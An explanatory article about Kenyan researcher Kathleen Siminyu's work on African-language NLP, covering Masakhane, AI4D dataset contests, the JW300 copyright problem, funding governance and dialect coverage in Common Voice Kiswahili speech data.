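# Kathleen Siminyu on African-language AI, Masakhane and community data governance

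## Who Kathleen Siminyu is and why African languages lack data

Kathleen Siminyu is a Kenyan researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, such as translation and speech recognition. She works on African languages, mainly Kiswahili (Swahili) and other languages of Kenya. Most of her work concerns how people who speak these languages can get technology that works, on terms they would accept. This includes producing the text and recordings used to train such technology, and deciding who may use them afterwards.

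After earning a degree in mathematics and computer science at a public university in Kenya, Siminyu became a data scientist at Africa's Talking, a Nairobi telecommunications company with a text-messaging product. She told the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *How Kathleen Siminyu created Kenya's go-to space for Women in Machine Learning* (2019) that she learned whatever skills the products required. For messaging, that could mean learning how to detect a text's language. The tools for African languages lagged far behind those for English, and she said on the Practical AI podcast episode *AI in Africa* that this gap drew her into NLP.

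She also had few people to learn from, so she and a colleague started Nairobi Women in Machine Learning and Data Science. Most of the early audience were men. When the organisers asked women why they had not come back, the women said they had barely followed the last session and wanted to take a course first. Siminyu advised other organisers to ask a community what it needs before deciding for it, and she later led a study that used roughly the same method.

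In 2019 she became regional coordinator of Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) Africa, a research network and funding programme, and held the post for its first two years, according to *Kathleen Siminyu*, a profile by the University of Pretoria research group DSFSI. Much of the job was finding communities that could use research money. In AI4D's interview *Kathleen Siminyu from Africa's Talking on women in African AI* (2019), she explained why she put language first. The average African, she said, lives in a village, speaks a mother tongue and manages perfectly well in it, but has no way into the digital economy. She wanted this person to have the voice assistants that already existed for other languages, and thought healthcare, education and agriculture would follow.

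Kathleen Siminyu was the Mozilla Foundation's 2021 Kiswahili machine learning fellow and helped to build a public speech dataset in that post, according to the foundation's profile *Kathleen Siminyu*. By 2022 she was also on an African Union committee drafting an AI strategy for the continent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Kathleen Siminyu* from that time; DSFSI describes this as a past role. She appears to hold three posts now. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) listed her as a researcher in November 2025. Masakhane, a research community for African-language NLP started in 2019, named her in October 2025 as board chair of its registered body, the Masakhane Research Foundation. She has been a trustee of the Deep Learning Indaba, which runs a yearly machine learning summer school in Africa, since 10 November 2023, and the British Charity Commission's register page *Trustees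 DEEP LEARNING INDABA LIMITED* still listed her as one of four trustees in March 2026. Her experience of building open datasets led her towards data governance, the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, use, change, sell or delete data, according to DAIR Institute's *Kathleen Siminyu*.

### What a language system learns from

Developers train a modern translation system on sentences in one language paired with human translations into another, instead of writing grammar rules into it. The program produces a translation, and a training procedure measures how far it is from the human version, then slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring the next attempt closer. This repeats over the whole collection, usually many times. Speech recognition systems are trained the same way, on recordings paired with written transcripts. The developers then test the system on examples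 they kept out of training. Such a system handles language that resembles its training examples and does badly on the rest, so developers can't build one for a language that has no examples.

*Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of speech models that Meta released in 2025. Meta first trained the underlying model to find regularities in about 4.3 million hours of audio without transcripts, which reduces the need for transcribed speech, but it still used 120,710 hours of transcribed speech in the next stage. For many of the languages the models cover, Meta had less than 50 hours, and for some less than ten.

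Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text, audio or software for training and testing systems, however many people speak it. Bambara, spoken mainly in Mali, has more than 15 million speakers, but few of them can write it, and those who can are slow. Recordings are therefore fairly easy to collect, but transcripts are not. Diarra and colleagues gathered 612 hours of spontaneous speech. Until then, the only open Bambara dataset for speech recognition held 30 hours of storytelling.

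Research attention is also uneven across African languages. In *Charting the Landscape of African NLP*, Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 734 papers published between 2019 and November 2024. The yearly count rose from about 47 in 2019 to more than 207 in 2023. The papers covered 2,271 African languages and dialects, but over 70% of these appeared in fewer than five papers. The number of speakers only partly explains which languages are studied most. Tsonga, with 2.5 million speakers, is among the 20 most studied, as are several other South African languages that rank much lower by number of speakers.

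Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020), with Siminyu as a co-author, argued in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* that the shortage goes beyond data and reflects systemic problems in society. A later analysis of 150 papers, which CLEAR Global summarises in *Lessons from advancing African language AI and insights on data scaling*, separates socio-political conditions, resources and artefacts, and treats the agency of the people concerned as a factor in all three. Siminyu gives the example of Kenyan parents who push their children to improve their English before their mother tongue, because English can get them a job in any office. The mother tongue thrives at home but hardly appears online.

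### The 2023 interview study

Siminyu's fullest account of how the shortage comes about is *Consultative engagement of stakeholders toward a roadmap for African language technologies*, written with Abbott and other colleagues and published in the journal *Patterns* in August 2023. The researchers began by listing everyone the technology might affect, using a method called Diverse Voices. They asked who was likely to develop it, who would use it, who would not (because of inequality, lack of interest or dislike of technology), whom it would affect decades from now, and whom they were likely to forget. Their answers to the last question included foreign companies and governments, and French- and Portuguese-speaking Africans, since all the researchers were English speakers. They then asked Masakhane's members to comment on the list.

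For each group, the researchers looked for two or three "experiential experts", people who could speak from their own lives or from work in an institution that supports the group, and they interviewed 12 in all. Siminyu and Jade Abbott, a co-founder of Masakhane, conducted the hour-long interviews, asking about each person's work, its hardest parts, and what better language tools might change. The researchers merged the transcripts into personas, composite portraits that occasionally include a fictionalised story, so a reader cannot tell whether a given complaint came from one person or several. They offered every interviewee co-authorship, and most accepted and helped edit the paper, which gave them a say in how it described them.

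The personas cover five roles in the making of language technology:

- **Content creators** are the journalists, novelists, copywriters and others who produce text, audio and video. Their writing software mishandles their language's accents and scripts, and sometimes their own names. Vocabulary can be missing as well: Sesotho has no word for feminism, and opponents use this to question whether feminism can be African.
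- **Language practitioners** translate, transcribe, label text for training and check what systems produce. A translator working in English or French can correct a machine's first draft, while a colleague working in an African language starts from nothing. For lack of money, untrained bilingual volunteers do much of this work.
- **Content curators** decide what goes into a dataset or a publication. Those with a social science background understand how a collection represents a community, and those with a computing background know what format a machine needs. Their training seldom covers both.
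- **Language technologists** build the models. Often they have to make the dataset first.
- **Language innovators** are entrepreneurs, with products such as digital keyboards for South African languages. They start with the language they speak and lean on friends for labelling, then find that each further language needs a new community of helpers or a budget.

The technologists also said that they often build systems that outperform those of multinational companies, because they speak the language and can judge the data and the output. The claim is plausible, but the study contains no measurements to support it.

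Siminyu and colleagues sorted the material into four themes: the importance of African languages to society, support for people who create content, the making of the technology, and data governance. The first theme includes a story about a person at a cash machine who could not withdraw money because they could not follow the English instructions. The second includes the example of the South African parliament, which has to provide for 11 languages. Its translation, interpreting and transcription units are each supposed to have at least five people per language, or at least 165 trained staff in total, but the department is often short of people. Better tools would help it, and its output, if sustained, would give developers a steady supply of text. The governance theme focuses on a drawback of open data, which is that a foreign company with money and computers can profit from a free dataset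 more easily than the people who made it.

Together, the interviews describe a cycle. Writers who have no keyboard for their language's accents, and no spell checker that knows its words, write more slowly or switch to English, so little text reaches the web. Technologists who want to train a system then find too few examples and have to create them, but volunteers cannot produce enough and there is no money to pay annotators. Because the dataset stays small or is never made, tools such as spell checkers and automatic first drafts don't get built, and the next writer faces the same problems.

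The people interviewed encounter the links in this causal chain in their daily work, which is some evidence for it, but nobody in the study measured how much more text a good keyboard would produce. For some languages, the main obstacle is different. *Sunflower* (2025), a paper on language models for Ugandan languages, reports that a substantial part of the available material exists only in print or as audio, so the missing step is scanning and transcription. The curators in Siminyu's study also raised copyright as an obstacle, since large publishers and broadcasters own much of the digital material and curators rarely have a lawyer to help them. And a keyboard does little for Bambara while few of its speakers write. The causal chain applies best to languages that people already write and would write more if the software let them.

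The 12 recommendations follow the interviews closely. The basic tools that should have priority are digital dictionaries and thesauruses, keyboards with the right accents, and spell checkers that recognise African names. Funders should spend more on creating and labelling datasets, and governments should use new tools to help carry out the language policies they already have. The education proposals are more support for Africans who want to learn African languages, earlier notice to pupils that language careers exist, professional training for multilingual people, computational linguistics in linguistics and journalism degrees, and more study of how Africans speak now, especially in cities. Developers should make tools against misinformation in African languages and should aim to assist translators instead of replacing them. The last two proposals, on governance, are for licences and funds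 to support legal cases against non-African corporations that use open African data, and for a toolkit and workshop on ethical data curation.

The study does not estimate the costs of its recommendations and mostly does not say who should carry them out. There is also some tension in its advice about translators. The practitioners felt secure in their jobs because the tools were so poor, but the study recommends improving the tools.

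Funding has since begun to arrive. Masakhane's African Languages Hub has a five-year programme for datasets, models and applications covering more than 50 languages. In August, Bwire (2026) reported in *Africa's AI Push Targets Languages Spoken by 500 Million People* on 26 African-language AI projects backed by Microsoft, the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Masakhane.

The study has clear limits as evidence. The researchers interviewed only twelve people, a small sample that they say may not be representative. They recruited mainly through Masakhane's weekly meetings and chat channel, so they mostly reached people who already believed in the cause or knew someone who did, and they held every interview in English. The larger gap is that they reported only on the people who develop the technology. They had also listed users, likely non-users and future generations, but left those groups for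 later work. The findings therefore don't cover the villager Siminyu described in 2019, who speaks only a mother tongue and has no way into the digital economy.

### Starting lower in the stack

Mozilla gave Siminyu a Rise25 award in 2024. In the accompanying interview, All Tech Is Human's *Mozilla's 2024 Rise25 Honoree Interview*, she said that technology now has a global audience, but developers keep building on a base that nobody designed for one. She called many attempts at inclusion "superficial" because they come at the higher levels of the technology stack, the layers of software and data that rest on one another. She did not list the layers, but going by the 2023 study, the lower ones would include keyboards, dictionaries and datasets, and a higher-level attempt would be something like adding a few African languages to a finished commercial product.

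Late inclusion has some value. Meta's speech models gave many languages their first speech recognition, which Diarra and colleagues welcome, though they point out how little data is behind it. Siminyu objects to where the investment goes. She would fund marginalized societies to decide which foundational technologies they need and to build them, because she thinks the results could be useful to everyone else too. She wants the same for research, which still draws mostly on Western bodies of knowledge. She would bring archivists, librarians and anthropologists into work on datasets, and more linguists into work on language tools.

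## Bringing speakers together and finding text they may use

Building the kind of foundational tools Siminyu wants requires people who speak the language and text they may lawfully use. From 2019 she worked on two efforts to recruit speakers. AI4D ran a contest for new datasets and then funded some of the teams to continue their work. Masakhane gave volunteers a translation system they could train the day they joined.

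### The AI4D contest and fellowships

AI4D first planned a contest for language models. Siminyu, Freshia and colleagues (2020) explain in *AI4D* that African languages were short of both the text to train such models and the labelled examples to test them, so the team decided to ask for datasets first and hold the modelling contest afterwards. Zindi, an African data science competition platform with more than 12,000 users, hosted the call for datasets, and 270 people registered over five months.

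Five judges, including Siminyu, reviewed the entries every month, because a program can score a model's accuracy but can't judge a dataset's quality. Each team had to submit a datasheet, a questionnaire about why and how they had made the dataset and what it contained. The judges gave up to 30% of the marks for how representative and balanced the text was, and an even mix of genres scored best. Size counted for 25%. Labels for a specific task, such as whether a post is positive or negative, counted for 15%, as did the language's scarcity online. The quality and the originality of the method counted for 7.5% each.

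These weights gave little advantage to the languages with the least text. A team working in one of them could gain at most 15% for scarcity and was likely to lose marks on size and mix of genres. Of the 40 datasets submitted, which covered 15 languages, 13 were in Yoruba or Kiswahili.

Most teams took their text from news sites, religious texts, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube because these were the easiest sources to get. One Yoruba–English entry combined proverbs from a Twitter account, dialogue from a film on YouTube and six chapters of a book that a student had translated for a bachelor's thesis. The team left the datasheet's question about third parties' rights blank. Siminyu and colleagues wrote that someone would have to assess the copyright in such material before publishing it. They also found that the best entries came from teams who already knew NLP research, that some entries were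 tiny, and that monthly judging led teams to submit their work in parts. They concluded that it would be better next time to choose a few teams and support them for longer.

The fellowships did this. The organisers had planned to fund five teams for six months, but according to *AI4D -- African Language Program* (2021) they invited nine, for three to four months each. Some money had also come free because the pandemic stopped a conference and a travel programme, as Orlic, Shawe-Taylor and Siminyu (2021) report in *Outreach Programme to Strengthen the AI4D Network*. The 29 researchers produced datasets in nine languages:

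- **Ewe and Fongbe:** parallel text for translation
- **Yoruba:** parallel text for translation
- **Kiswahili and Chichewa:** documents sorted by topic
- **Tunisian Arabizi** (Tunisian Arabic in Latin letters): social media posts labelled by sentiment
- **Wolof:** data for text-to-speech
- **Twi and Luganda:** one dataset each

AI4D then held five modelling contests. The one on Tunisian sentiment drew 539 people, and the best entry labelled 94% of posts correctly. A translation contest drew 134, of whom 11 reached the leaderboard. The nine languages have 300 million speakers, and Orlic and colleagues say the fellowships reached all of them, but far fewer people can have used the datasets.

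### Masakhane's shared notebook

Masakhane began at the Deep Learning Indaba in Nairobi. Jade Abbott and her co-founder, Laura Martinus, had trained translation systems for several South African languages and brought their method as a notebook, a document that combines explanations with code the reader can run. The timing helped because many people there, Siminyu recalled on Practical AI, had learned the basics at earlier Indabas and wanted something to specialise in.

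Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues (2020), in *Masakhane*, describe the set-up, which took a newcomer through roughly these steps:

1. Open the notebook in Google Colab, a service that runs code on Google's computers and lends out a graphics processor free for a few hours.
2. Type in the code of the language, such as "yo" for Yoruba.
3. Let the notebook fetch English sentences and their translations from JW300, a collection taken from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. It covered 101 African languages.
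4. Remove the English sentences that belong to a common test set. Without this step, someone who later trained one system on many languages could be testing it on sentences from its own training data.
5. Prepare the text, which includes cutting words into smaller pieces so that the system can cope with rare ones.
6. Choose the size of the model and train it with Joey NMT, a translation toolkit with documentation for beginners.
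7. Translate the test sentences and compute a BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short runs of words the output has in common with a human translation.
8. Publish the data, code and score online, where the next speaker of the language can improve on them.

Siminyu estimated that the whole exercise took an hour or two. She trained models for Kenyan languages this way, and Julia Kreutzer, a researcher at Google Translate, helped her with bugs over the community's chat channel. People who did not want to write code could label text or check translations, since anyone who spoke two languages could help some project. Weekly meetings followed a template so that anybody could chair them. By 14 February 2020 the community had 144 participants, 25 of whom had published results for 28 African languages.

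### What the 2020 study can show

Later that year, the community described its first year in the participatory study by Nekoto and colleagues. By then the community had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries and had published 46 benchmarks, meaning trained models with scores for others to beat, including translation from English into 39 African languages. Some participants also made new text. A Nigerian group translated its own writing, including personal religious stories and undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian participant met Damara speakers to collect phrases about clothing, songs and prayers.

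The authorship rules were unusual. In the first paper, the members listed their names in random order after the symbol ∀ ("for all"), which stood for the whole community. The 2020 study puts the same symbol before more than 40 names, listed in reverse alphabetical order by first name. Siminyu has said that the authors include native speakers who helped with annotation and evaluation, work that often gets only an acknowledgement.

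For the human evaluation, 11 volunteers corrected 707 machine translations across nine languages in ten days. The researchers took the sentences from a COVID-19 survey and TED talks to test how systems trained mostly on religious text handled other subjects. They scored each translation against its corrected version.

| Language | Training examples | BLEU, JW300 test | BLEU, corrected COVID-19 survey | BLEU, corrected TED talks |
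|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 | – |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.3 | – | 7.9 |
| Hausa (two evaluators) | 333,845 | 41.1 | 27.0 and 26.6 | 20.4 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 | – |
| Kiswahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | – | 60.5 |

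Shona and Kiswahili, like Yoruba, scored at least as well on the new text as on JW300, so Nekoto and colleagues go too far in concluding that the JW300 score overestimates quality in every language but Yoruba. The two sets of scores also aren't strictly comparable. An evaluator who makes few changes to the machine's sentence produces a reference that resembles it, which raises the score on the new text. The Yoruba evaluator changed very little, and the Igbo evaluator had to settle on one dialect when the system's output mixed several. Because the new scores are inflated, the low ones are stronger evidence of poor quality. The Dendi system looked passable on JW300 but was useless for a health survey.

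The researchers call the study an experiment on whether participatory research can help translation for low-resource languages, and they judge it by the number and variety of participants, languages and results. It shows that people without research training could produce and publish this work within a year, but it can't show that participation was the cause, because there was no comparison group and many of the languages had no earlier system to compare with. A few paid programmers with the same notebook and the same JW300 text could probably have trained 46 models too, and only 33 participants contributed the benchmarks. The human evaluation is better evidence for the method, since a team without Dendi or Fon speakers could not have done it.

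AI4D and Masakhane can't be compared fairly, because AI4D asked for new data, which is harder to produce than a model trained on existing data, and because Siminyu, Abbott and others worked on both. Still, the two records suggest that an open contest mostly rewards people who already have the skills, while Masakhane's notebook and mentors helped beginners acquire them.

### The loss of JW300

Relying on a single religious source skewed translations even before anyone raised legal questions. Siminyu described this on Practical AI as the "biblification" of translation systems. One word kept coming out as "canon", which is common in religious writing but rare in conversation.

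*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) describes JW300 as a crawl of jw.org, the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. Most of its text comes from the society's magazines, *Awake!* and *The Watchtower*, so it is inaccurate to call it Bible text, as Siminyu and others have, or to say it consists mainly of biblical translations, as the legal case study *Masakhane* does. The magazines cover everyday subjects as well as doctrine, but they are still missionary writing in one publisher's style. The dataset's language labels were also unreliable. Of 417 language codes, 48 were for sign languages, and the text under them was mostly English or Spanish. The "Zambian Sign Language" data paired English sentences with copies of themselves.

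Masakhane's members had not compiled JW300, which was openly available online. When they asked lawyers at Strathmore University in Nairobi whether they could use it, the lawyers found that the copyright notice on jw.org prohibited text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of text. Melissa Omino, who heads the university's intellectual property centre, recalls in *The NOODL license* that the members asked how an American company could own text in African languages. The organisation behind jw.org said it had not known of the dataset, and had it taken down. Masakhane asked for permission after the fact and never got it. The case study dates the lawyers' finding to 2023, which is hard to reconcile with Siminyu's account, since she was already describing the withdrawal and the months of waiting around the start of 2022.

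Whether the use was unlawful depends partly on where the researcher is. In the European Union, research organisations may mine text for scientific purposes even if a website's terms forbid it. In the United States, fair use might have covered Masakhane's non-commercial work, though the website's terms could still have been a problem. Most African countries have no clear rule. Masakhane's members were spread across many of them, and Siminyu has asked how she is supposed to tell a researcher in Burundi one thing and a colleague in Kenya another when both work on the same dataset.

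### Asking the media, and scraping the web

News archives would be a more varied source, and Siminyu tried to get them. In a talk in Linz that O' Nascimento summarises in *Reclaiming AI for Africa*, she said a private Kenyan media company was enthusiastic at first, then asked for $30,000 for 8,000 sentences that the researchers had scraped from its site, or $3.75 a sentence. At that price, a collection the size of the Kiswahili training set in the 2020 study would cost about $3.3 million. The two sides eventually agreed on $5,000, just so that the work could be published. A South African broadcaster refused on commercial grounds to give access to its multilingual news archive, even for academic use.

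These are her accounts of the negotiations, and the companies may see them differently. A publisher can sell its archive, and a free public dataset would make that harder. The case for free access is stronger when the public has already paid for the material. Okorie (2023), in *Copyright, Data Mining and Developing Models for South African Natural Language Processing*, argues that researchers at public institutions should not need a copyright licence to use works held by public bodies. That exemption would not cover an archive held by a private company in Nairobi.

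The alternative is to scrape the web without asking, as many large developers do. Kreutzer and colleagues, many of them Masakhane members, tested the quality of text collected this way for smaller languages. They checked 205 language-specific parts of five large public collections of web text, sampling 100 random lines from each where there were that many. For every line, one of 51 volunteers recorded whether it was in the right language, whether it was language at all and, in parallel text, whether the translation was correct.

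In 87 of the 205 parts, less than half the sample was usable, and 15 had no correct sentences. African languages were among the worst affected, including Bambara, Luganda, Somali and Wolof. Much of the "Shona" text in one collection was actually Kinyarwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi. Kreutzer and colleagues think people had missed these problems because they averaged over all sentences, so good results for English and other large languages hid the poor results for the others. In the CCAligned collection, 54% of sentences were correct when averaged this way, but only 29% when each language counted equally.

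The percentages are rough. The auditors deliberately chose many of the smallest languages, and some volunteers did not speak the language they were checking and had to use dictionaries. On the other hand, they were told to be lenient about translation mistakes. Automatic filtering by language raised the share of correct Lingala text in CCAligned from 8% to 80%, but it also removed half of the good sentences and left about 3,000, probably too few to build anything with. Scraping also leaves the copyright problem unsolved, since the pages still belong to someone.

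Masakhane turned to making its own data, which is slow and expensive.

### Who pays and who chooses

Masakhane registered as a foundation around the start of 2022. Siminyu was pleased, but she told Practical AI that it also worried her. The foundation could now receive money directly, so someone would have to decide which projects got it. Until then, members had started projects themselves. For example, nobody had made it a priority to train systems to find names in text, but one member organised meetings, recruited people and ended up with a paper at a leading conference. Siminyu feared that funding might stifle this distributed leadership, and said she would hate Masakhane to change "because now money is available".

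Masakhane had previously received some money through partners. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, had backed four of the six proposals from a Masakhane consortium, according to Masakhane's *Lacuna Fund* page. Independent researchers led the projects, and partner organisations handled operations, law and ethics. That seems a reasonable way to accept a grant while letting the researchers keep the leadership.

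Funding amounts are larger now. *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* (Cheney, 2025) reported that the Gates Foundation and other donors were in talks with Masakhane about a hub for African NLP research. The foundation whose board Siminyu chairs anchors the resulting Masakhane African Languages Hub, which has staff for grants, finance and operations.

The Hub, Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org back the 26 projects of August 2026 through a programme called LINGUA Africa. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* suggested up to $50,000 in cash for a project that creates data and up to $250,000 for one that puts language technology to use in a field such as health or farming. Projects could also get Microsoft and Google cloud computing credits, worth up to $400,000 for the second type of project. All projects must contribute openly licensed resources.

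It is less clear who chose the winners. In *Announcement Successful Applicants*, the Hub describes the initiative as its third call for proposals. Microsoft thanks Masakhane, the Gates Foundation and Google.org for their "close collaboration and support" in the selection, which reads as if Microsoft ran it. Neither names the judges or says how they settled disagreements.

LINGUA Africa received more than 800 applications, 85% of them from Africa, and funded about 3%, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). All the winners are organisations, five of them based outside Africa. About ten of the 26 project titles mention health or medicine, one of the funders' priority areas. The number of health projects fits Siminyu's worry that whoever holds the money will set the agenda, but health may have been just as common among the rejected applications. Two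 of the grants are evidence against that worry, because neither looks like a project that a technology company would have thought of first. HausaNLP, a Nigerian group, won support for speech tools that handle four Hausa dialects, and Arusha Technical College won support for a Tanzanian Sign Language dataset.

Grants to outside organisations are also weak evidence of what Masakhane's own volunteers are doing. To find out whether money has stifled them, someone would have to compare how many projects members started without a grant, and how many people led those projects, before and after 2022. Nobody seems to have published these figures.

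## Building speech data that represents a language's speakers

Even a large collection of recordings can leave out many of a language's speakers. Siminyu worked on this problem during her Mozilla fellowship, as part of Common Voice's Kiswahili team. Mozilla launched Common Voice in June 2017 as a website where volunteers read sentences aloud and check each other's recordings. The Kiswahili work had three years of funding, and the team hoped it would lead to voice tools for farming and finance.

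### From a written sentence to an error rate

Text has to be collected before speech, because volunteers need something to read. Mozilla Common Voice accepts sentences of fewer than 15 words that are in the public domain or whose owner signs a waiver, and two reviewers must approve each one. Reviewers check spelling and grammar and reject digits and abbreviations, which people read aloud in different ways, as Siminyu, Reid and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Tolerance of Repetition Before Performance Degradation*. The team struggled to find Kiswahili text that met these rules, so it ran writing competitions with the Hekaya Arts Initiative, a writers' collective in Mombasa. By March 2026 the entries made up 24% of the sentences, according to the Kiswahili datasheet for that month's release, *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (Mozilla Common Voice, 2026).

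A contributor then sees one sentence at a time and records it. The platform first shows sentences that nobody has read yet, and goes through the list again when those run out. Early on, recordings came in faster than text, so some sentences ended up with as many as 30 recordings.

Other volunteers listen to each clip and vote on whether it matches the text and is clear enough. Two votes in favour make it valid. Most of these volunteers are native speakers without linguistic training, and the team wanted a varied group so that clips would not be rejected for their accents. Fewer people chose to validate clips than to record them, and by version 16 volunteers had reached a decision on only 48% of the clips. Siminyu (2023), in *Community Building Activities for Kiswahili Automatic Speech Recognition*, traced features of the dataset to the preferences of the communities that made it, and this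 backlog appears to be one of those features. The researchers trained on the roughly 400 hours that had been validated and left more than half of the audio unused.

They divided the valid recordings into 60% for training, 20% for checking progress and 20% for the final test. They kept all recordings of the same sentence in one part, and did the same with all recordings by the same speaker, so the test contained only new sentences and new voices.

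To test whether repeated recordings of a sentence are useful, Siminyu and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on one recording per sentence, then on up to two, four, eight and 16. Errors fell up to eight recordings and rose at 16. They conclude that 16 is too many, but the last step added only 0.6 hours of audio, and the extra clips were often disputed, with perhaps four votes for and three against. The evidence for using up to eight is stronger, though the experiment can't separate the effect of more voices from that of more audio. The number of recordings per sentence matters to anyone who downloads the data, because the ready-made training set in the March 2026 release contains only 46,735 clips, or about 68 of the 392 valid hours.

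The usual measure of success is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says ten words and the system gets one wrong and drops another, the word error rate is 20%. A single Kiswahili word can express a whole English clause (*nitakuambia* means "I will tell you"), and one misheard sound makes the whole word count as an error. Researchers therefore often report the character error rate too, which was about 10% for the recogniser trained on up to four recordings per sentence.

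An average error rate can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose speakers of the standard language say 90% of the words in a test and the system gets 15% of them wrong, while dialect speakers say the other 10% and it gets 40% wrong. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 40 = 17.5%. A developer who sees only this figure will think the system is nearly as good for everyone as it is for standard speakers. The developer also has little reason to help the dialect speakers, because cutting their error rate from 40% to 22% lowers the average by 1.8 points, the same as cutting the standard speakers' rate from 15% to 13%.

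### What the team learned from linguists

To measure such gaps, the team had to know which groups to test. Earlier research had found that speech recognition worked better for men than for women, and better for people under 30 than for older people. In *Corpus Development of Kiswahili Speech Recognition Test and Evaluation sets*, Siminyu, Amran and colleagues (2022) expected accents and dialects to matter too. Siminyu worried that an application built for one place could do much worse a couple of hundred kilometres away. Between September and November 2021, the team worked with Kiswahili linguists and language experts to find out which differences to look for.

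The linguists also taught them how Kiswahili was standardised, a history the Mozilla Foundation recounts in its article on the project. Missionaries who wanted a standard form of Kiswahili each favoured the dialect spoken where they were stationed. German missionaries argued for the dialects of Mombasa, Pate and Tanga, and English missionaries for Kiunguja, the dialect of Zanzibar. In 1930 the Inter-territorial Language Committee, whose members were all Europeans, chose Kiunguja. The committee then approved the school textbooks. The Europeans who wrote and reviewed them shortened some words and changed the meaning of others, and the standard came to differ even from the Kiunguja that people in Zanzibar spoke.

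Siminyu described the consequences in a March 2022 talk, which Magallanes Blanco, Couldry and colleagues (2023) published in *Decolonizing Data, One Language at a Time*. At school and in other formal settings, people who learned standard Swahili keep correcting native speakers. The native speakers come to believe that what they speak at home is wrong, which linguists call linguistic insecurity. They drift towards the standard, and some dialects are now close to extinction.

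Siminyu counts 23 known dialects of Kiswahili, 13 of them more widely used than the rest. The linguists chose the most widely used dialects and variants, then did fieldwork to develop texts that reflected them, for people from those communities to read. The resulting subsets cover Kiunguja, Kibajuni, Kimakunduchi, Kimvita (the dialect of Mombasa), Kipemba, Kitumbatu and the Kiswahili of inland Tanzania, which is a variant rather than a coastal dialect. Siminyu told Practical AI that people on the coast tend to group all inland speakers together, although she can hear the influence of English in Nairobi and would expect that of French in Congolese Kiswahili.

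The team planned first to use the subsets to test whether recognisers did worse on these speakers. If so, developers could fine-tune a system for a particular place by training it further on recordings from there. A small subset is hard to split between these two uses, because recordings used for training are no good for testing.

### Who is in the recordings

In her March 2022 talk, Siminyu reported 655 hours of Kiswahili and a target of 1,000 to 2,000 hours within the coming year. Version 16 of Common Voice had 1,081 hours. Growth has nearly stopped since then. The number of speakers rose only from 1,484 in Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* of September 2025 to 1,518 in March 2026. Total hours fell from 1,119 to 1,064 over those six months even though the number of clips rose, so Mozilla has probably changed how it measures clip length. Kiswahili isn't among the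 fastest-growing languages in *Release live*, Mozilla Common Voice's June announcement of version 26.0.

The project reached the lower end of its target for recorded speech, but only 392 hours are valid so far. Kiswahili is well behind Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, which has 2,384 hours in the same Mozilla Common Voice release, 84% of them valid, and about 1.4 million sentences compared with 140,000 for Kiswahili. On average, volunteers have read each Kiswahili sentence about five times.

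The balance between men and women is much better. Rebecca Ryakitimbo, a colleague of Siminyu's, led a Gender Action Plan that identified what kept women from taking part, set out ways to address it and tracked progress against targets. The plan covered the whole project, from collecting data to designing applications. One practical reason for it was that most farmers in the local communities were women, so a farming tool that didn't work for women would fail most of its intended users. As of March 2026, women had recorded 37% of the clips and men 34%, with no gender given for the rest. The plan probably helped, though Siminyu already described the gap as slight in 2022.

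Age groups are still unevenly represented. Among clips whose speakers gave an age, people in their twenties recorded 72%. Ten people in their fifties and sixties recorded 7%, and nobody gave an older age. Siminyu and colleagues tried to make up for the shortage by shifting the pitch of some recordings to imitate other voices. This never helped, and in one setting it more than tripled the character error rate. They think they lowered the pitch so far that the speech became unintelligible. A smaller shift might work better, but for now the shortage can only be fixed by recording more older people.

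The dialects are harder to find because only about 7% of the clips carry a label for the speaker's variety of Kiswahili, and most of those are in the standard or come from inland Tanzania. Kimvita, one of the dialects passed over as the standard in 1930, has 15 clips by two people. Five of the seven varieties for which the linguists helped to build subsets aren't in the table. Their recordings may be in the collection without a label, because speakers choose whether to give one. One of the datasheet's five sample sentences uses *moya* for the standard *moja* ("one"), which looks like dialect.

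Speakers labelled only 15 clips as Kimvita, too few for a developer relying on those labels to calculate a meaningful error rate. Siminyu's team had separate dialect subsets, but it removed them from its 2025 experiments and left the dialect test to future work. Nearly four years after the linguists were engaged, the team had not published figures showing whether, or by how much, its recogniser did worse on dialect speech. It also reported no error rates by gender or age.

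### How well current systems do

Large speech models from American companies now support Kiswahili. According to O' Nascimento, Siminyu said in her Linz talk that much of what such companies say about African languages is "performative inclusion" and that their models often fail basic tests of quality. Her criticism is too sweeping if it is applied to what the models can do after more training. Akera, Walukagga and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Speech Data is Necessary for ASR in African Languages?*, fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on between one and 1,400 hours of Kinyarwanda. The word error rate fell below 13% with about 50 hours and kept improving up to 200 hours.

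Kiswahili already has more valid speech than that. The two languages differ, and hours that repeat the same sentences are less useful than hours of new ones, but the result suggests that another few hundred hours of young people reading standard Kiswahili would add fairly little. The project would probably gain more from recording older people and dialect speakers. Even fine-tuned recognisers still make mistakes on Kiswahili names and on long words made of many parts, and a single score for the whole language doesn't show how well a recogniser works for Kibajuni speakers.

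### What a few minutes of speech can do

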